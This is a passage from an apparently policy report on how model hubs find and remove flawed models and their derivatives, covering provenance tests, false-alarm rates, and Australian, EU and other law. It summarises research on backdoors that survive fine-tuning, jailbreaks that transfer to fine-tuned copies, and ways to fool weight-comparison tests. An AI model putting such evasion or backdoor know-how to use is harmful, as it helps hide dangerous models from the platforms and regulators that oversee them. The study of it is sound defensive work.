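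No removal described above is known to have ended a model's circulation. In 2019 GitHub took down copies of DeepNude, software that generated fake nude pictures of women, after its creator had withdrawn it. Gorwa and Veale still found several versions on GitHub in autumn 2023. People can also share models without hubs. After Meta restricted its first LLaMA language model to researchers, someone put it on BitTorrent, a network that lets users exchange files directly. In 2023 developers launched Shoggoth, a model-sharing system designed so that no company could moderate it.

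Still, most copies probably get little use. One archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice*, a copy of a copy of Microsoft's largest speech model, each recorded three downloads in a month. If the 2.36 million downloads of the leading copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are also a monthly count, that copy was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times as often. A hub that removed only that copy could interrupt a lot of use, at least until another copy replaced it.

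Hugging Face's download counts don't measure how many people a removal stops from getting a model, because they exclude copies shared through BitTorrent or downloaded from other hubs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among the site's ten most-downloaded models in August 2023, but a later fall in downloads could also have happened because better image generators came out.

The choice of cases probably makes removal look less effective than it is, because journalists write about withdrawn models whose copies spread, not obscure ones that nobody saved. Hugging Face could correct for this by publishing monthly download counts for every model it removes and every copy it knows about.

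Downloads are also only a rough guide to harm. Thorn recommends measuring how common abuse material is before and after a platform acts. In June 2023, it sampled online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse and found that photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files shared there. In a later sample, the share was around 1%. Sampling again and recording which models offenders used could show whether they moved away from Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway removed it in August 2024. It would still be difficult to separate the effect of the removal from the effects of newer models and police action.

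## Finding copies and derivatives of a removed model

Delisting a model blocks only one repository, so re-uploaded copies and derivatives stay online. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes about 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, and 7% to models altered two or more times, such as a compressed copy of a fine-tune.

Third-party software also refers to specific models by name. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had listed as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects, and 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces referred to at least one. Some of the projects use the models only for testing. If Hugging Face delisted one of these models, a project's owner could switch to any copy that Hugging Face had missed.

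### Matching identical files

The simplest way to find a copy is with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. A hub that keeps the hashes of the files it removes can check each new upload against the list almost instantly. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, so visitors to the Civitai archive that 404 Media described could look up a renamed model this way.

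A hash can't show that two files are similar, though. If someone changes one of the laboratory's seven billion weights by a tiny amount, the model will behave as before but the file will have a completely different hash. Compression and further training change far more weights, so they also produce a new hash, as does saving the same weights in another file format.

Hash checks would still have caught the archived copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that was identical to Runway's original. They take little compute and are almost never wrong, so a hub has no good reason to skip them.

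### What uploaders declare

To find derivatives, a hub can start with the field where uploaders name a model's parent. Staff could follow these links from a flawed model to its children and grandchildren, using family trees like those in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

But the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent, though some of the rest had none because their developers had trained them from scratch. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the records as almost entirely "on the honor system" and notes that Hugging Face has asked volunteers to help fill the gaps.

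Nguyen and colleagues used the same field to look for derivatives of the 16,977 unsafe models. Only 136 of the models had any declared children, and those children totaled 419. The true number is probably higher, because the search couldn't find derivatives whose makers had left the field blank.

Better records exist for a few models. *Model Maps* (2026) uses developers' technical reports to trace by hand what 15 well-known model families were built on. A hub could do the same when it investigates one important model, but not for all 3 million models. Someone who deliberately re-uploads a removed model is unlikely to name it as the parent, so the hub has to examine the model itself to find that copy.

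### Comparing what models write

A fine-tuned model usually keeps many of its parent's output patterns. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used this to test whether one model was derived from another without access to the weights. They gave two models the same short, random prompts and measured μ, the share of prompts on which both produced the same next word or piece of a word.

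Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so a high agreement rate (μ) is weak evidence of parentage on its own. The researchers therefore added control models that weren't the suspect's parents. To count as a parent, a model must agree with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose a suspect agrees with the flawed model on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. A z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a score of about 3.9. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. Each extra control adds another chance of a fluke, so the researchers tighten the threshold as they add controls. With ten controls, the clearest result must have a probability below 0.5% (5% divided by ten), the next below 5% divided by nine, and so on.

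Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. In these trials, the test had to pick the parent from a list. A hub would already know which flawed model it was looking for, and in trials of that easier task, nearly all the reported matches were correct.

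The result depends heavily on the control models. With only four randomly chosen controls, more than 90% of the matches were wrong in the more varied of the two model collections. If none of the controls writes software, two unrelated models that do can look as if one was derived from the other.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same test to another set of language models. The test found 146 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Those results are impressive, but Nikolić and colleagues designed the test assuming nobody would try to evade it. A hub would also have to run every suspect model, which takes far more computing power than reading a file.

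### Comparing the weights

A hub holds the files, so it can compare the weights directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing elements, called hidden units, in an arbitrary order. If two laboratories train models separately, the 500th unit in one will resemble the 500th in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order, so the 500th unit of a fine-tuned copy should still resemble the 500th of the original.

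The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions. It uses Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the difference in position between two paired units. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, every d is zero and r is 1. If the models are independent, the pairing is effectively random and r is close to zero. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would line up at least this well, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

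Researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. All 69 related pairs had tiny p-values, many too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the derivatives had been trained further on more than a third as much text as the original. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread between 0 and 1, as expected.

Someone could fool this test by reordering the hidden units, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues built a version that resists this by comparing two sets of weights within each layer, since any reordering has to change both in the same way. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones just as clearly. It also works on models with different layouts.

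Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares models using small samples of their weights. For a model with seven billion weights, it takes about two minutes and reads 100–300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. It can also recognise many compressed copies. One compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape.

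At two minutes per model, one computer would need more than 11 years to check 3 million models, but 1,000 computers could finish in about four days. Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month in 2025, according to Horwitz and colleagues, and about five computers could check new uploads at that rate.

The modelDNA tool can't read repositories that contain only older ".bin" files, which use the risky Pickle format. It also failed to match a 48-layer model to the 32-layer model its makers had expanded. Merged models have several parents, and modelDNA can estimate each parent's share if the user supplies a list of candidates. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published recipe. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent,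 with a stated level of confidence that none is missing.

Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an old one's answers, because the new model doesn't reuse the old weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests another weight-based method, counts distilled models as unrelated. The method did well on ordinary derivatives, scoring three derivatives of Meta's Llama 2 between 0.336 and 0.996 and seven independent models with the same layout below 0.00005.

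| Method | Identical copy | Compressed or fine-tuned copy | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes | No | No |
| Declared parent | If the uploader is honest | If the uploader is honest | If the uploader is honest |
| Comparing outputs | Yes | Usually | Possibly |
| Comparing weights | Yes | Usually | No |

### Relatives that aren't descendants

Most of these tests show that two models are related, but not which came first. Suppose the laboratory had built its chat model on Llama 2, and an attacker had inserted a backdoor through the laboratory's training data. Every other model built directly on Llama 2 would match the laboratory's model but would not have inherited its backdoor.

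Li and colleagues try to identify which of two related models is the parent by comparing both with a third member of the family, which they call a witness. The changes that lead from a parent to two separately trained children usually point in unrelated directions. The changes that lead from a child to its parent and to its sibling point in similar directions, because both begin by undoing the child's own training. The researchers measure how much the directions overlap from each of the two models and conclude that the one with less overlap is the parent.

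This rule identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions in a test on 176 language models from 16 families. The researchers checked its answers against what uploaders had declared, which may sometimes be wrong. Accuracy was lower, at 82.4%, for distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also tries to distinguish degrees of kinship, using more than 110 pairs of models. A hub could use such methods to decide which models to examine first, but an error rate of nearly one in five is too high for removing siblings automatically.

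### Whether a derivative inherits the flaw

Even a confirmed descendant may not have its ancestor's flaw. But when the flaw is in the training data, proof of descent is enough to establish it, because, as Horwitz and colleagues point out, a model implicitly inherits the data behind its ancestors. If a developer trained a model on abuse images, every derivative that reuses the weights builds on those images, whatever its maker does later.

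For malicious code, the file format matters more than the weights. Nguyen and colleagues examined a popular text classifier that scanners had flagged because loading its file could run code. Only four of its 24 declared fine-tunes had moved to Safetensors, a format that stores numbers without code. The rest kept the older format, and scanners hadn't checked most of them. The older format makes an attack possible but doesn't prove that a file contains one, so the hub should scan each derivative. The warning on a parent model's page doesn't carry over to its children. Scanners had flagged 43 of all 419 declared children of unsafe models.

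Backdoors often survive further training, though usually in a weaker form. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that existing types lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, but a backdoor designed to last kept more than 99%. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned for an unrelated task. The model did that task almost as well as one without a backdoor (91.55% accuracy against 91.68%), so an ordinary quality check wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

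People who make derivatives may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to ignore that trigger. Adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. The follow-up training removed almost all the surviving backdoors.

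This could serve as a patch when no clean version of a model exists. But the researchers tested only one model, with eight billion weights, and found traces of the original trigger inside it even after the harmful behaviour had stopped. Their paper also describes earlier work in which a distilled model learned to leak data because an attacker had tampered with its teacher model's inputs. Comparing weights would not link the distilled model to its teacher.

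Derivatives also inherit a model's weak resistance to misuse. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that jailbreaks developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tunes than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) warn in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* that fine-tuning can also damage a model's safeguards by accident. A derivative may therefore be easier to misuse than its parent, even if the parent has no reported flaw.

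A hub should use descent from the removed model to decide which models to test for backdoors and jailbreaks, and should test each one before removing it. A clean result wouldn't rule out a backdoor, even when staff know its trigger, because a weakened backdoor may work only some of the time.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when flawed models are rare. Suppose that 3,000 of a hub's 3 million models are flawed derivatives, and the hub scans every model with a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other models. The detector would correctly flag 2,850 models and wrongly flag about 15,000.

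| | Flawed derivatives | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,850 | 14,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 2,982,015 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,997,000 |

The detector flags 17,835 models, but only 16% of those flags are correct. If the hub removed every flagged model, it would take down about five harmless models for each flawed one. Staff would need nearly 3,000 hours to check every flag at ten minutes each.

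The published tests may do better. Li and colleagues' rerun of the output test caught 91% of derivatives, with a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. At those rates, about 69% of flags would be correct. But the false-positive rate is based on a single error in 2,400 comparisons, so the true rate could be five times higher, in which case only about 30% of flags would be correct.

Bin Adil and Aamir report no false positives in 107 comparisons, but they warn that this doesn't prove errors are impossible. A test that wrongly flags nearly 3% of unrelated models could get the same result by luck, and at that rate a scan of the whole site would produce more than 80,000 false alarms.

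A hub can reduce false alarms by searching only models with the same internal layout as the flawed one. If 100,000 models shared that layout, including all 3,000 derivatives, the detector in the illustration would raise 485 false alarms and about 85% of its flags would be right. But the hub would miss any derivative whose maker had changed the layout.

A hub could also require much stronger evidence, accepting only matches with a p-value below one in a billion, because related models had very small p-values in Zhu and colleagues' study. If the test's assumptions hold, a scan of 3 million models would then produce almost no matches by chance. But it would still flag siblings and other relatives, so staff would have to work out how each match was related to the removed model and whether it had the flaw.

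### Passing controls down to derivatives

When a developer gates a model on Hugging Face, other people's copies and derivatives don't have to impose the same conditions. Iofinova and colleagues want hubs to apply a base model's access controls to everything derived from it, and to enforce this with automated similarity checks. Their main concern is impersonation. A criminal could fine-tune an open model on someone's emails and use it to write convincing messages to that person's friends.

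If a developer gates a model because of a known risk, anyone with the file can bypass the gate by uploading it to an open repository. The proposed hash check would detect unmodified copies with almost no risk of a false match, so a hub could reasonably apply the original gate to them at once.

Derivatives are harder to handle than copies, partly because a wrong match would put a gate on an unrelated developer's work. At an illustrative false-positive rate of 0.5%, checking 100,000 uploads a month would produce about 500 wrong matches. Gating a correctly matched derivative could also be unfair, because its maker may have fixed the flaw that led to the gate. Merged models raise a further problem when their parent models have different conditions. If the base model's owner decided who could download every derivative, a large company would gain control over work that its own licence allowed others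 to publish freely.

Hubs could avoid much of this by warning users about derivatives before restricting access to them. When staff confirm a serious flaw in a model, the hub could automatically put a notice on every declared derivative saying that its parent has a known flaw and that nobody has tested this version yet. A mistaken notice would do less damage than mistakenly restricting access, and the derivative's maker could have the notice removed by showing that the derivative passes a test. For undeclared derivatives, the hub could contact the uploader privately first, since the match might be wrong. The hub would gate or remove a derivative only after a test had confirmed the flaw.

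Iofinova and colleagues also suggest that hubs could slightly alter the weights in each download, so that they could trace an unauthorised copy to whoever leaked it. They don't test whether the mark would survive compression or fine-tuning. Altering the weights would also give every download a different hash, and the hub would have to record each one to keep identifying copies by hash. Honest users would lose some privacy, because the hub could trace any copy they shared to their account.

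## Australia's duties for model distribution platforms

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary for hubs, but Australia has made some of them compulsory. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, regulates "model distribution platforms" as a class with its own duties under the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). The standard took effect on 22 December 2024 and applies to hubs anywhere in the world, but only so far as they serve people in Australia.

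The standard is about illegal material. Its main duties for hubs concern child sexual exploitation material and "pro-terror" material, which includes content that encourages a terrorist act or explains how to carry one out. A model that readily produces either kind has a safety flaw, so hubs already have something close to a duty to act on this narrow group of flaws.

According to its *Explanatory Statement* (2024), eSafety rejected the industry's draft code in May 2023 because the draft didn't give the community appropriate safeguards. eSafety then wrote the standard itself.

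### Which websites count

A website is a model distribution platform if one of its purposes is to make machine-learning models available and it allows users to upload models. Hugging Face and Civitai clearly meet both conditions. A site where a company offers only its own models for download doesn't qualify, because users can't upload models to it.

A hub's service includes its models and the sample images and forum posts around them. It mostly doesn't include text or pictures that someone generates with a downloaded model, unless they end up on the hub. Complaints are an exception, because a hub must let Australians report illegal material that its models have generated, even if the hub has never stored it.

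The standard also imposes fewer duties on hubs than on other services that generate images or text. If such a service could produce illegal or sexually explicit material, its provider must normally build in features to prevent child sexual exploitation and pro-terror outputs. It must also test its models regularly and promptly adjust them in response. But a hub that lets visitors run models on its own site is exempt from these stricter rules. The exemption seems to cover Hugging Face's Spaces, which are browser apps that the company can stop at any time. The standard's closest equivalent to a duty to test and repair models therefore doesn't apply where a hub has the most control.

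### What a hub must do

Under section 13(3), the hub's contract with its users must require account holders to have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk of someone using any model they upload to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The contract must also let the hub suspend, restrict or remove a model that someone has used this way. Hugging Face's terms already gave it a broad power to remove content, so the requirement on uploaders was the bigger change.

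Section 13(5) requires a hub to enforce its terms "in an appropriate way" once it becomes aware that an uploader has broken this requirement. If eSafety takes the hub to court for failing to do so, section 13(6) places an evidential burden on the hub, which must produce evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate. eSafety justifies this burden by saying that only the hub knows the uploader's history and the context of the breach. A hub therefore has good reason to log every report and decision, and the standard requires it to keep records of its compliance for at least two years.

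Section 15(4) applies even if nobody has broken the hub's terms. Once the hub becomes aware that the account holder, or a user in Australia, has used one of its models to make or share either kind of material, it must take "appropriate action". According to a note in the standard, this includes limiting access to the model. eSafety intends the section to cover models that people download and run elsewhere.

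If police in Melbourne tell a hub that a man made abuse images with an image generator he downloaded there, the hub has to act on that information, even if he never uploaded the images. It could, for example, gate the model, block it in Australia or delist it. The standard sets no deadline for this, but the hub would have to remove any abuse images he posted there "as soon as practicable".

Suppose a researcher shows that the same model could easily make such images, but has no evidence that anyone has done so. Section 15(4) wouldn't apply, because it depends on actual use. Under section 13, however, the hub would have to ask whether the uploader had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk and, if not, enforce its terms. Section 13 is therefore more useful for preventing harm, because it can require a hub to act on a known flaw before anyone exploits it.

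How much a platform must do depends largely on what is "appropriate". Section 11 lists the factors to consider, including how well an action would protect Australians and whether it is proportionate to the risk, given the service's scale and reach. For a breach of the hub's terms, the factors also include the seriousness of the material and the likely reduction in risk. Hugging Face, with more than 18 million users, would have to do more than a hobbyist's website.

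The list doesn't mention the model's lawful users or whether copies are available elsewhere. It isn't exhaustive, so a hub could consider both, but the hub can't know how much weight eSafety or a court would give them. The hub could also argue that blocking a model only in Australia is enough, since the standard covers only its service to Australians. Such a block would do little to stop someone abroad from downloading the file and passing it on.

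Hubs must give Australians an easy way to report illegal material, acknowledge each report promptly, investigate it and tell the person who made it the outcome. They must not tell other users who made a report without that person's consent. Hugging Face's report menu opens a public discussion, so the company also needs its private reporting channel to meet this rule.

Unlike file-storage services, hubs don't have to scan for known abuse images. But section 22(2) requires them to have systems that "effectively disrupt" attempts to make or share child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The standard gives hashing as an example, in connection with known abuse images. eSafety could argue that a hub should also keep the hash of any model it removes to disrupt such attempts and block identical uploads, though the standard doesn't specifically require this.

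Since 22 December 2025, eSafety has been able to demand a compliance report from a hub once a year. The hub must state how many models it found in breach of its terms on these two kinds of material, how it found them and what it did about them. If eSafety published the figures, outsiders could compare how often each hub removes models.

### GitHub's objection

eSafety wrote to GitHub, the code-sharing site, in early May 2025 and told it that it was a model distribution platform. The regulator thought that GitHub's terms probably lacked the required condition for uploaders. It also questioned whether GitHub was complying with section 15(4), and gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example, citing research that people had used this image generator to make child sexual abuse material. GitHub might have removed the original, eSafety wrote, but "the same or substantially the same model" was still available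 there.

This reading of section 15(4) is broad. eSafety relied on general research and didn't point to a particular user in Australia. It also treated evidence about the original model as a reason to act on copies. If eSafety is right, a hub can't ignore a copy just because the misuse reports are about another repository. The community copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face would seem to raise the same problem.

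GitHub replied on 24 May that distributing models wasn't one of its purposes. It blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MiB, while models often take up several gigabytes. Its separate system for large files has a limit of 2 to 5 GiB per file, and GitHub said few people used it. It added that most of what it hosts is unrelated to AI. Some projects contain code and documentation for models, often with links to weights stored elsewhere.

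eSafety rejected these arguments on 5 June. Distributing models need only be "a" purpose of the site, it wrote, not the main one, and the company's GitHub Models feature was enough to show that purpose. Users could upload a model through the large-file system or split it into several files. Being "ill-suited" to the task didn't mean that GitHub didn't allow it. eSafety added that related code and documentation also counted as "models" under the standard.

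eSafety has the better of the argument about file sizes. The laboratory's compressed chat model from earlier, at 3.5 gigabytes, would fit within the upper limit as one file, and the full 14-gigabyte version would fit as several. People had also used GitHub to share copies of WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it.

eSafety had weaker grounds for relying on GitHub Models. GitHub answered that this was a separate, curated catalogue, that users couldn't upload to it, that GitHub didn't host the models in it, and that nobody could turn off their content filters. eSafety had used one feature to meet the first condition and another to meet the second. That may be a fair reading of the definition, which applies to a service as a whole, but it could bring in sites that few people think of as model hubs.

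GitHub also argued that it fitted the rules for social media because developers follow one another, discuss projects and contribute to each other's code. This could matter more than file sizes, since under Australian law a social media service can't also be the kind of service the standard covers. But according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), a social media service must have social interaction as its sole or primary purpose. GitHub's argument is harder to accept because the company, in the same email, described its platform as "at its heart" a system for tracking versions of code.

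GitHub's last concern was that it couldn't detect the misuse of models it didn't run. That is true of any hub whose users download models, but section 15(4) requires a hub to act once it learns of misuse, not to detect misuse on other people's computers. The emails eSafety has released don't record whether GitHub accepted eSafety's position.

### Hugging Face's new terms

In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and survivors of abuse. The new terms require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk of their models being used to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. In the announcement, eSafety also compared hubs to app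 stores and called them "gatekeepers".

The new terms apply to all account holders, so Australian pressure has also changed the contract for uploaders in other countries. But the terms will have little effect unless the hub enforces them. In July 2026, eight months after eSafety's announcement, Brandstätter (2026) reported for MLex, a legal news service, that researchers had accused Hugging Face of giving people access to tools capable of generating child sexual abuse material. The accusation doesn't prove that the company broke Australian law, which would depend on what it knew and how it responded.

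When eSafety announced the change, a company that broke the standard could face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million per contravention, based on a maximum of 150,000 penalty units at A$330 each. The unit rose to A$364 on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), so the maximum for later contraventions should be A$54.6 million. This is well under 1% of the $12.93 billion Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face, though penalties for several contraventions could add up.

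Only a court can impose such a penalty. eSafety can also issue a formal warning or an infringement notice, accept a binding promise to comply, or ask a court for an injunction. It didn't generally enforce the standard during the first six months. By 20 January 2026 it had issued two formal warnings under this standard and a related one, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), a collection of briefing papers. One went to the maker of a video-chat app and the other to a provider of "nudify" websites, which make fake nude pictures of people, so neither went to a model hub.

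eSafety then had seven formal investigations open under its codes and standards, and it had begun examining whether Elon Musk's company xAI had complied over its chatbot Grok. eSafety lists AI models that can create child sexual exploitation material among its enforcement priorities, so hubs could well face closer attention.

The video-chat case shows how eSafety can act through distributors. After eSafety found the app had broken the law, it reminded Apple and Google of their own duties, and both removed the app from their stores. The app's provider later suspended all access from Australia, including through its website. A model's developer couldn't cut off access to weights that people had already downloaded.

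### Flaws outside the standard

The standard covers only a small part of what can go wrong with a model. The table shows how it applies to the kinds of flaw described earlier.

| Known flaw | Must the hub act under the standard? |
|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model file | No |
| Backdoor that harms the model's users | No, unless it leads to child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material |
| Agent that attackers can easily hijack | No |
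| Weak resistance to misuse | Only for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material |
| Abuse images in the training data | Perhaps, if the uploader hasn't taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk |
| Guardrails removed on purpose | Perhaps, for the same reason |

Read strictly, the uploader requirement in the last row could cover many of the more than 6,000 chat models on Hugging Face that were deliberately trained to stop refusing requests. Someone who trains a model this way would struggle to show that they had taken steps to prevent it from giving instructions for a terrorist attack. Hugging Face could answer that removing all these models would be disproportionate, particularly those that security researchers use. eSafety could help by stating what it expects from people who upload models trained to stop refusing requests.

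The standard largely doesn't cover models for making fake nude pictures of adults. eSafety acknowledges that it can't use these rules against such systemic abuse, though it has other powers to seek the removal of particular images. These duties would therefore not apply to most of the celebrity models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, unless the models depicted children.

A second instrument, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), covers pornography, self-harm content and some other material that is unsuitable for children. It came into force on 9 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)*. Under the code, a hub's policies or terms must tell customers to follow Australian content laws, and the hub must take proportionate action against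 those who don't, such as warning them or suspending their accounts. The hub must also give users a way to report breaches. The code doesn't specifically require a hub to remove or update a model.

Hubs have no general duty under the standard to look for dangerous models. An earlier draft would have required them to report how many of their models someone could foreseeably use to make child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) explains that the regulator dropped this requirement after hearing that hubs couldn't identify such models. It also dropped requirements for hubs to employ enough safety staff and to assess possible safeguards before changing their services. A hub that never tests its models may therefore learn of fewer flaws and have fewer to act on, although it must still investigate users' reports.

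The standard also doesn't require anyone to update a flawed model. If a developer releases a version of an image generator that can no longer make abuse images, the hub needn't tell people who downloaded the old version or point new visitors to the safer one. It might have to restrict the old version, but only if it knew that someone had misused it or that the uploader hadn't taken appropriate steps. Even then, the uploader could argue that the steps were appropriate when they uploaded the model, since the standard doesn't clearly require them to keep improving it.

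Hubs can restrict a flawed model but usually can't fix it. Developers are better placed to repair one, but the standard places few direct duties on them and heavier duties on hubs. eSafety puts companies that supply models to other businesses in its lowest risk tier. They mainly have to provide certain documents on request and tell eSafety about new features that significantly increase the risk of harmful output. eSafety limited their duties while the industry was still developing and the government was considering broader regulation.

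## How European, British and American law reaches model hubs

Australia's standard treats model hubs as a separate class, but none of the main laws in the European Union, Britain or the United States does. Hubs there come under laws for websites that store users' posts, for AI products or for software in general. American law mostly protects hubs that do nothing about a known flaw. European law comes closest to requiring hubs to act, but usually only when the flaw also makes the model illegal.

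| Law | Does it cover a hub? | What triggers a duty? | What must the hub do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, as a host | A report or other knowledge of illegal content | Decide on the report, and remove or block illegal content quickly or risk liability |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Not for other people's models | Mostly the developer's release of a model | Nothing directly |
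| EU AI Act, ban on undressing apps | Directly, only for apps the hub offers as its own | An app made for this, or one that foreseeably does it without adequate safeguards | Keep its own apps within the ban |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not for hosting alone | Commercial supply of software | Pass on reports of flaws and stop supplying software that breaks the rules |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Probably not | An official order or a report about a dangerous product | Act within days |
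| UK Online Safety Act | Yes | Awareness of illegal content | Take it down swiftly |
| US Section 230 | Yes, as a protection | None | Nothing |

### Europe's rules for hosts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It covers any service that stores information at a user's request, including hubs that store model files. Because hubs also show those files to the public, they count as "online platforms" and have further duties, though the smallest companies are exempt from most of them. Hugging Face's terms refer uploaders to certified dispute bodies, which the DSA introduced.

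Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove or block the content. This is weaker than a duty to remove, because a hub that ignores a report loses a defence, but someone still has to bring a case against it under another law.

Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically, giving their reasons, the exact web address and usually their name and email address. The host must confirm receipt, decide carefully and without delay, and tell the person the outcome. A report counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.

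A report on the Mir2k models, which carried a Windows trojan, would easily meet that standard if it identified the file and the malware, but a report that a common jailbreak works on a chat model probably wouldn't. The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or through a related activity, and no general European law sets a minimum refusal rate for models. An agent that attackers can easily hijack may therefore be legal to host, even if it is dangerous to use.

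For other flaws, the law is less clear. Deliberately distributing tools for breaking into computers is a crime across the EU, so a backdoor that someone planted in a model's weights for that purpose could make the model illegal. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal too, but it is unclear whether weights trained on a few of them are. A hub that received a report about Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have argued that answering this question took the kind of legal examination that Article 16 doesn't require of hubs.

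The DSA deals with one disincentive to look for flaws. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection merely because it investigates its own site in good faith, but it still counts as knowing about anything illegal it finds.

Article 8 bars authorities from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, but it doesn't rule out narrower orders. In a 2019 case about insults on Facebook against an Austrian politician, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical copies of a post. The order could also cover posts with equivalent wording, provided that Facebook didn't have to assess each one for itself. The case was decided under an earlier law with the same ban on general monitoring.

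By analogy, a court could probably order a hub to block every file with the same hash as an illegal model. An order to find all the model's fine-tuned descendants would be much harder to justify, because staff would have to run similarity tests and then judge whether each descendant had the same defect. That looks like the independent assessment the court wanted to avoid.

Uploaders also gain rights when a hub removes a model or makes it less visible because it is illegal or breaks the site's terms. Article 17 requires the hub to give the uploader specific reasons, including whether the decision followed a report. The uploader then has at least six months to complain through the platform for free, and can also go to an outside dispute body. Hugging Face removed singing models of Xi Jinping in 2023, before these rules applied to it, but today it would have to give the uploaders its reasons.

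People who only download a model get no such explanation. If the homework helper stops working because a hub removed the model behind it, the DSA doesn't require the hub to tell the company why.

### The DeepSeek app as a test of "illegal content"

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, used Article 16 to report DeepSeek's phone app to Apple and Google as illegal content. This use was unusual because she objected to the app's data transfers rather than to anything it displayed. She had concluded that DeepSeek was sending German users' personal data to China without the safeguards that EU data protection law requires. In May she had asked the company to make the transfers lawful, stop them or withdraw the app from German app stores, but it had not complied.

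After Kamp's report, Apple and Google had to examine her complaint promptly and decide for themselves whether to remove the app. A data protection authority could have investigated and fined DeepSeek, but the company had no office in the EU, and Apple and Google were easier to reach.

The case matters to hubs because the alleged illegality lay in the developer's conduct, not in the file that people downloaded. The DSA's definition supports treating content as illegal on that basis, since content can be illegal "in relation to an activity". If that reading is right, someone could report a model on a hub because its developer had broken the AI Act, even if the file looked harmless. The hub could reply, often with good reason, that it can't judge a developer's compliance from a web page. A formal finding by a regulator would make such a report much harder to dismiss.

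Kamp's complaint about the app wouldn't apply to DeepSeek's open weights. Someone who runs them on a laptop sends no data to China, and a European cloud company that hosts them can keep its customers' data in Europe.

### The AI Act puts the duties on developers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from the systems built with them, such as chatbots and browser apps. For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the duties fall on "providers". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to providers that place such models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based.

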